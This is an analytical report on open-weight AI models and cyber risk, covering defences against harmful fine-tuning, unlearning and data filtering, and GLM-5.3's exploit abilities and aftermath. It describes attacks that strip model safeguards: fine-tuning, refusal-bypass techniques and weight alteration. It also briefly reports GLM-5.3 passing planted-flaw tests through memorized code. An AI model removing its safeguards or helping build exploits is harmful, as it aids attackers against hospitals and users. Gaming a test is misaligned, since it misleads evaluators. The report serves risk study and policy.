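Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. A method called Booster did well against a much weaker attack, with no more than 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. (Each step is one update of the weights, using a small batch of examples.) With tuned settings, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company whose training data accidentally includes a few harmful examples. But an attacker can train for longer, and every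 Booster setting the researchers tried left harmfulness at 0.82 or more after the full-strength version of the same attack.

A model trained to resist one kind of tampering may still be vulnerable to another. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR alongside SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general abilities. They used two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning, so neither triggered this damage. The stronger attack succeeded on 73% to 96% of harmful requests to a SEAM-defended Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the benchmark, compared with 85% to 97% for an ordinary Llama.

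TAR did better, but it is hard to tell by how much. On HarmBench, one table gives an attack success rate of 33% and another gives 77% for what the paper describes as the same search. On BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests, both tables give 26%, compared with 85% for the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues suggest adding their stronger attack to the training, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. This would help only against attacks the developer had thought of.

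Tests by a defence's own developers tend to overstate how well it works. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defence in other researchers' tests resisted several hundred steps. They also know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has published results from harmful fine-tuning tests done before release.

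### Unlearning

Removing a model's refusals would achieve little if the model lacked the dangerous ability. Unlearning tries to remove that ability after pretraining by training the model to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its other abilities. It aims to make the ability harder to recover, because an attacker would have to teach the model the subject again.

In practice, an attacker has to reteach the model very little. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt on models with 800 million parameters, using it to remove knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens for each removed subject reversed most of the effect, which suggests that unlearning had mainly made the knowledge harder to reach.

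With code, it is also hard to tell forgetting from general damage. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that existing methods made coding models forget the chosen code but often made them much worse at programming in general. *UNBIND* (2026) notes that this complicates measurement, since a model that stops reproducing a forbidden program may have forgotten it or may no longer be able to program well. Both are about removing particular pieces of code, for reasons such as copyright or security. A model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities would be harder to remove, because it isn't stored in any one program.

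*UNBIND* leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters its internal signals as it runs. This suits a hosted model, but a user who runs the model themselves could use the same weights without the added component.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. It also makes the dangerous ability harder to acquire, and it has worked much better than unlearning.

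The best-known test comes from EleutherAI, an open research group, and UK AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The looser filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

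Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without hurting their performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it soon undid the defences that the researchers had added after pretraining.

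In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone could undo this filtering for less than $100, even at ten thousand steps. They calculate that one fine-tuning run took about ten hours on a single high-end chip, at a rental cost of around $50.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the right training data, which may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. They think good fine-tuning data on biological threats could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

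Maiwald and colleagues tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it might be higher for a leading model, but it would have to rise enormously to deter an organised group.

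More precise filtering makes relearning harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was about 1/30.

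The same experiment compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the medical ability after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The advantage of filtering over unlearning therefore depends on how precisely the developer filters.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. This matters for coding agents because an agent with web search can look up a vulnerability it has never seen. Extra safety training reduced the problem, but none of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

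A developer may also want to keep the dangerous ability available to verified customers. Roland and colleagues built a model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. During training, text on a subject mainly updates that subject's module. The developer can leave the module out of the version it releases and keep it in a hosted version for approved users. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. It also avoided training a separate model for each group of users.

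Modules also worked better than data filtering when labels were incomplete. When half of the training data had no subject label, the model with its module removed did as well on the subjects it was meant to lack as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a related method when some of the labels on biology text were wrong. This matters for code because nobody can label every file on the internet as offensive or defensive.

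### Whether filtering can work for code

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that a model picks up from a small part of that data. It works much less well on tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is of the first kind. Someone can learn chemistry, medicine and most of biology without reading the papers on how researchers made a particular virus more infectious, and those papers are a small part of the scientific literature.

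Filtering has had uneven results even in biology. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss. In the protein experiment, most of the damage from filtering was to performance on one family of viruses, the retroviruses, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family barely changed.

Hacking involves facts too, and a developer could filter out some of them, such as malware source code, descriptions of how to evade particular antivirus products, and step-by-step accounts of past break-ins. A filtered model would probably be less useful to a novice who wants complete ransomware. It would also be less useful to a malware analyst, though a removable module could restore the knowledge for approved customers.

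The skill of exploiting software is harder to separate from the skill of fixing it. To fix a memory error, a programmer has to understand which input triggers it and how the program behaves afterwards. An exploit developer needs the same understanding, then works out how to control that behavior. The ExploitBench tasks that GLM-5.2 accepted show how close the two jobs are, since the model starts from the patch that fixes the flaw. Filtering everything relevant to exploitation out of the training data would also remove security advisories, bug reports and many ordinary patches. The model would then probably write less secure code and miss more flaws.

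A model could also learn much of the skill from material that no filter would flag, such as the millions of ordinary programs, manuals and debugging sessions that show how software fails. Reinforcement learning on software tasks rewards a model for finding out why a program misbehaves, whatever documents the developer removed from the training data. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question, and also ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data.

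The experiment with removable modules included both cybersecurity and code, but it doesn't show whether the ability to write exploits can be separated from ordinary coding ability. Its cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and its specialised code was Lisp, a programming language whose distinctive syntax makes it easy to label and separate, while exploits are written in the same languages as other code. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and didn't ask them to find, fix or exploit a flaw. They acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

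Relearning is probably cheaper for hacking as well. The cost of expert data might slow down someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of biological threats, but malware is already on GitHub, where RMCBench got its examples. Published exploits and accounts of past attacks are also easy to find. An attacker who wanted to undo the filtering would need to create little data.

A direct test would compare two coding models trained on the same data, except that malware and exploit write-ups were filtered out for one of them. Researchers would measure how well each model finds, repairs and exploits flaws, then fine-tune the filtered model on public security material and measure it again. If filtering reduced exploitation much more than repair, and exploitation stayed low after the fine-tuning, filtering would be worthwhile for an open-weight coding model. If filtering reduced both by similar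 amounts, a developer could make the model safer only by making it worse at security work, and its users would have good reason to choose a competitor's model.

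## Whether the controls reduce harm once capable open models exist

A developer that made its coding model worse at writing exploits would prevent little harm if attackers downloaded a different model. Account checks and classifiers on closed models have the same limitation, because they stop requests to only one model. How much harm they prevent depends on what a blocked user does next.

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. Substitution, or switching from a controlled model to another that will do the job, lowers the marginal risk of publishing one more model. It also lowers the benefit of controlling one:

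harm prevented = B × (1 − s × r)

The harm a control prevents is B(1 − sr), where B is the harm it blocks at first, s is the share of that harm whose perpetrators switch to another model, and r is how effective the substitute is compared with the controlled model. In a hypothetical case where a control blocks 100 attacks, 70% of the attackers switch, and their new model is 90% as effective, the control prevents 37 attacks. If everyone switches to an equally good model, it prevents none.

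The share who switch probably varies a lot. A novice who meets a refusal may give up, but an organised group will nearly always try something else, so a control hinders that group only to the extent that the other model is less capable. Arguments about open-weight models mostly concern r because benchmarks can estimate it, while s is much harder to observe.

### What to compare a model with

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should compare its model mainly with the open-weight models people can already download, since those also have no provider who can intervene. A closed model's abilities matter only to the extent that misusers can use them. If a closed model can write advanced exploits but its filters stop nearly everyone from obtaining them, an equally capable open-weight model could still add a great deal of risk.

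A company deciding whether to restrict a closed model needs to compare that model with whatever the people it turns away would use instead. That will often be the best open-weight model, though it could be a competitor's closed model with weaker checks.

A comparison with no AI is useful for a different decision, such as how much a government should spend on protecting hospitals. Attackers had search engines, published exploits and their own skills before language models existed, so the government needs to know how much all the available models together have added to attackers' abilities.

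Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative effect. If ten successive releases each make attackers 10% more effective, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases make attackers about 2.6 times as effective.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Testing only the published version would have understated the risk, so the company's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

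OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes training an open-weight model separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. The researchers then compared the retrained models with open and closed ones on evaluations of severe risks.

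The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the weights. In a version of the study for a machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

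The comparison with o3 is most useful as evidence that gpt-oss stayed below a level OpenAI considered dangerous, whether or not o3 would help criminals much. The comparison with other open-weight models is a better guide to marginal risk.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in a favorable result. But its retraining of the model was a fairly demanding test, because OpenAI knew how the model had been made and had far more computing power than most attackers. The 2025 test could not include later improvements in agent software, which may let the same weights accomplish more. Even so, gpt-oss's marginal risk has probably fallen since its release, because an attacker choosing a model in late 2026 can download much stronger ones.

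### Four to seven months behind

The same argument for release would be harder to make for the strongest open-weight models of 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

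Part of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

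The other part comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out. The headline range therefore understates how far DeepSeek lags on long attacks.

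UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. They also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a well-run company. However, the institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Open models' lower prices make substitution easier. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length range run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. An attacker could therefore afford many more attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, although extra attempts help only on tasks it has some chance of solving.

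The estimate covers closed models up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive between August and November.

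In July, capable open models still looked some way off. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

### GLM-5.3 from launch to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It made the model by further fine-tuning GLM-5.2, with no new pre-training or changes to the architecture. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

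Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities and had not intended such a large gain in exploiting them. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been released two months earlier, so anyone with enough computing power and a large supply of training tasks could in principle have made a similar improvement. To measure the full risk of publishing GLM-5.2, a worst-case test like OpenAI's would have had to include that kind of training. Few groups could reproduce what Z.ai did, but those groups are also the most capable of a serious attack.

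Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its protections. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access to the model, in controlled environments under a tiered scheme. KrASIA says the limits applied to the most sensitive cyber functions, which Z.ai at first reserved for partners and verified users.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. According to the article, Z.ai added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could be released with the weights, but the delay gave partners time to look for flaws in their software.

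OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". GLM-5.3's weights were due around 28 August and were public by early September at the latest. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models.

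### Anthropic's findings

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model can build complete exploits without human help and that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They add that the same abilities can help defenders.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did, which is better evidence than the ExploitBench score alone that something had changed since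 June.

Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to a human expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Three techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64%, 92% and 100% of simulated safeguard tests. None worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. For the 100% result, Anthropic altered GLM-5.3's weights, which cost about $4,400 in computing on its first attempt and barely reduced the model's ability. Outside developers published similarly altered versions within days of the model's release. Claude's customers cannot alter its weights, so that part of the comparison reflects the decision to keep the weights private more than the quality of Claude's training.

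The simulations measured whether the model would help with attacks. They did not run any code, so some of the attacks it helped with might have failed.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, whose models are cheaper, and has an interest in showing that restricting Mythos Preview was worthwhile. However, its central finding is that a free download nearly matches a model it had considered too dangerous to release widely, which is not especially flattering to its own products. Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

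The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

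Irregular found a problem with another common test, in which researchers plant flaws in open-source code and ask the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original code can identify what the researchers changed. This would not help an attacker find a flaw that was already in the original, so scores on these tests can overstate how well a model would do against real software. Closed models also use memorized code, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the absolute scores.

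### Estimates of the gap after GLM-5.3

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer gap than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Since GLM-5.3 launched in August, those are the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

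| Estimate | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| UK AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The figures for GLM-5.3 can all be reasonable if its gap to the frontier varies by skill. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill in which Z.ai reported its largest jump, but completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's long attacks. UK AISI had seen the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on the cyber ranges. An attacker who can plan an operation and needs the model only to build the exploit therefore faces a shorter gap than one who wants the model to do everything.

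### The time that restricting Mythos Preview bought

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The head start for the vetted defenders who could use it began on that date.

- To the launch of GLM-5.3 on 14 August: 129 days.
- To the planned release of the weights around 28 August: 143 days.
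- To 6 September, the latest likely date for the weights: 152 days.

The head start was therefore about 20 weeks, or at most 22, including two weeks due to Z.ai's delay. If Epoch's index is accurate, GLM-5.3 is still behind the models of April, so the head start may not have ended for long attacks that need little human direction.

Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview private does not account for all of the 20-week head start. GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump the same month, and OpenAI sold that model to the public with refusals and filters. If those safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have used GPT-5.5, and keeping Mythos Preview private would have gained much less time. Anthropic could also have sold Mythos Preview to everyone with strict classifiers, which would have preserved some of the head start. The 20 weeks measure the difference between restricting the model and publishing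 its weights in April, which Anthropic was never likely to do.

The selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Users are protected from a flaw only once the software's developer has fixed it and they have installed the update. For example, one of these organisations might find a flaw six weeks after the announcement, the developer might take twelve weeks to fix it, and a hospital might take another six to install the update. The hospital would be protected from that flaw in week 24, a few weeks after attackers could download GLM-5.3.

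The time before a fix reaches users is often called the patch gap. Publishing a fix can make this period more dangerous, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, developing one exploit for a publicly known flaw with GLM-5.3 cost $20.40. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. A hospital that installs updates twice a year gains little from a 20-week head start, no matter how many flaws the partners find.

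In Epoch AI's work on the patch gap, researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and link them together. This produced a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, even if they didn't click on anything. The result closely resembles Anthropic's browser result, but Epoch AI doesn't sell a competing model.

OpenAI is now trying to give defenders time in the same way with GPT-6 Cyber, which it announced on 5 November for a small group of vetted customers. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one of similar ability would appear between early March and early June 2027. UK AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, so defenders would be unwise to count on the later date.

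### Lambert's argument and Black October

The researcher and commentator Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that people who warned of crippled infrastructure had made a testable prediction that was turning out wrong. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought the release would only have accelerated an existing rise in security incidents.

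Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed a rush of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a code management platform. People began to call it Black October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after a suspected theft worth billions.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view. He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. He now distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder to protect their users, which he expects, and public infrastructure going down, which he had not seen.

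His original argument relied on a period of five or six weeks, which is a short time for attackers to adopt a new model and break into a network, and for someone to discover the intrusion and publish an account of it. But the warnings are vague. Anthropic wrote in April that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe", but it didn't say how much damage it expected or by when, so almost any level of damage would be compatible with its warning.

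Anthropic and Lambert both accept that GLM-5.3 has roughly the exploit-building ability that made Mythos Preview alarming. They disagree more about what happens after the model finds a flaw. Anthropic stresses how cheaply an attacker can now get a working exploit. Lambert stresses the other steps an attack needs, such as getting victims to visit the website in Epoch's Firefox example. He also thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defence, and trusts software companies to patch the most urgent problems in time.

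Lambert is right about the remaining steps, but they protect some targets better than others. A large company may notice stolen files leaving its network and can install an update overnight, while a small clinic may do neither. Sending the clinic a link to a malicious website has always been one of the easier parts of an attack.

Other writers think the attention paid to Mythos Preview was misplaced. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run agents could let criminals manage several break-ins at once, with the models doing most of the work. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, but Saxe's argument depends more on privacy than on peak ability, since no provider can see what a self-hosted agent is doing.

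An article in Lawfare, a publication on security law and policy, concludes from substitution that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their own and private systems. That is sensible advice for a government planning several years ahead, but it goes too far as an argument against restricting models now, because securing those systems takes time and restrictions can give governments some of that time.

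### Evidence of attacks

Almost all the evidence about GLM-5.3 concerns what it can do. ExploitBench, Irregular's simulated networks and the two browser demonstrations show its abilities under controlled conditions, and several independent groups broadly agree about those abilities. There is much less evidence that anyone has used an open-weight model in a serious attack. Blanco reports that nobody had publicly attributed such an attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

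An attack on Taiwan's government comes closest to showing harm from an open model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this doesn't establish that the attackers used an open one. The discovery also came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so it isn't evidence of that release's effect.

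Black October isn't good evidence of attacks either. A disclosed vulnerability may mean that a defender found it first, and some of the rush could come from defenders searching with the same models. Lambert cautions against reading much into the Binance theft, because cryptocurrency companies have suffered large hacks for years. He gives no evidence linking the theft or the vulnerabilities to a particular model. The Wall Street Journal reported that the wave had strained incident responders, which suggests that the extra work was real, whatever caused it. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working.

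Lambert also noted in October that most publicly documented attacks involving AI had used closed models. That is true of the cases Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025, but the companies could describe them because they had the accounts and logs. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented server leaves no such record with Z.ai. If criminals were moving from closed models to open ones, the number of documented AI attacks could fall while the real number rose.

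Incident responders are better placed to find out whether attackers switch to open-weight models when hosted ones are restricted. They sometimes recover an attacker's tools or gain access to the server behind an attack, and could report whether they found model weights, agent logs or connections to a hosting service. A few dozen such reports, including ones where responders found no AI, would be better evidence than another benchmark. They would also help to show whether attackers were using the newest open-weight models or older, cheaper ones.
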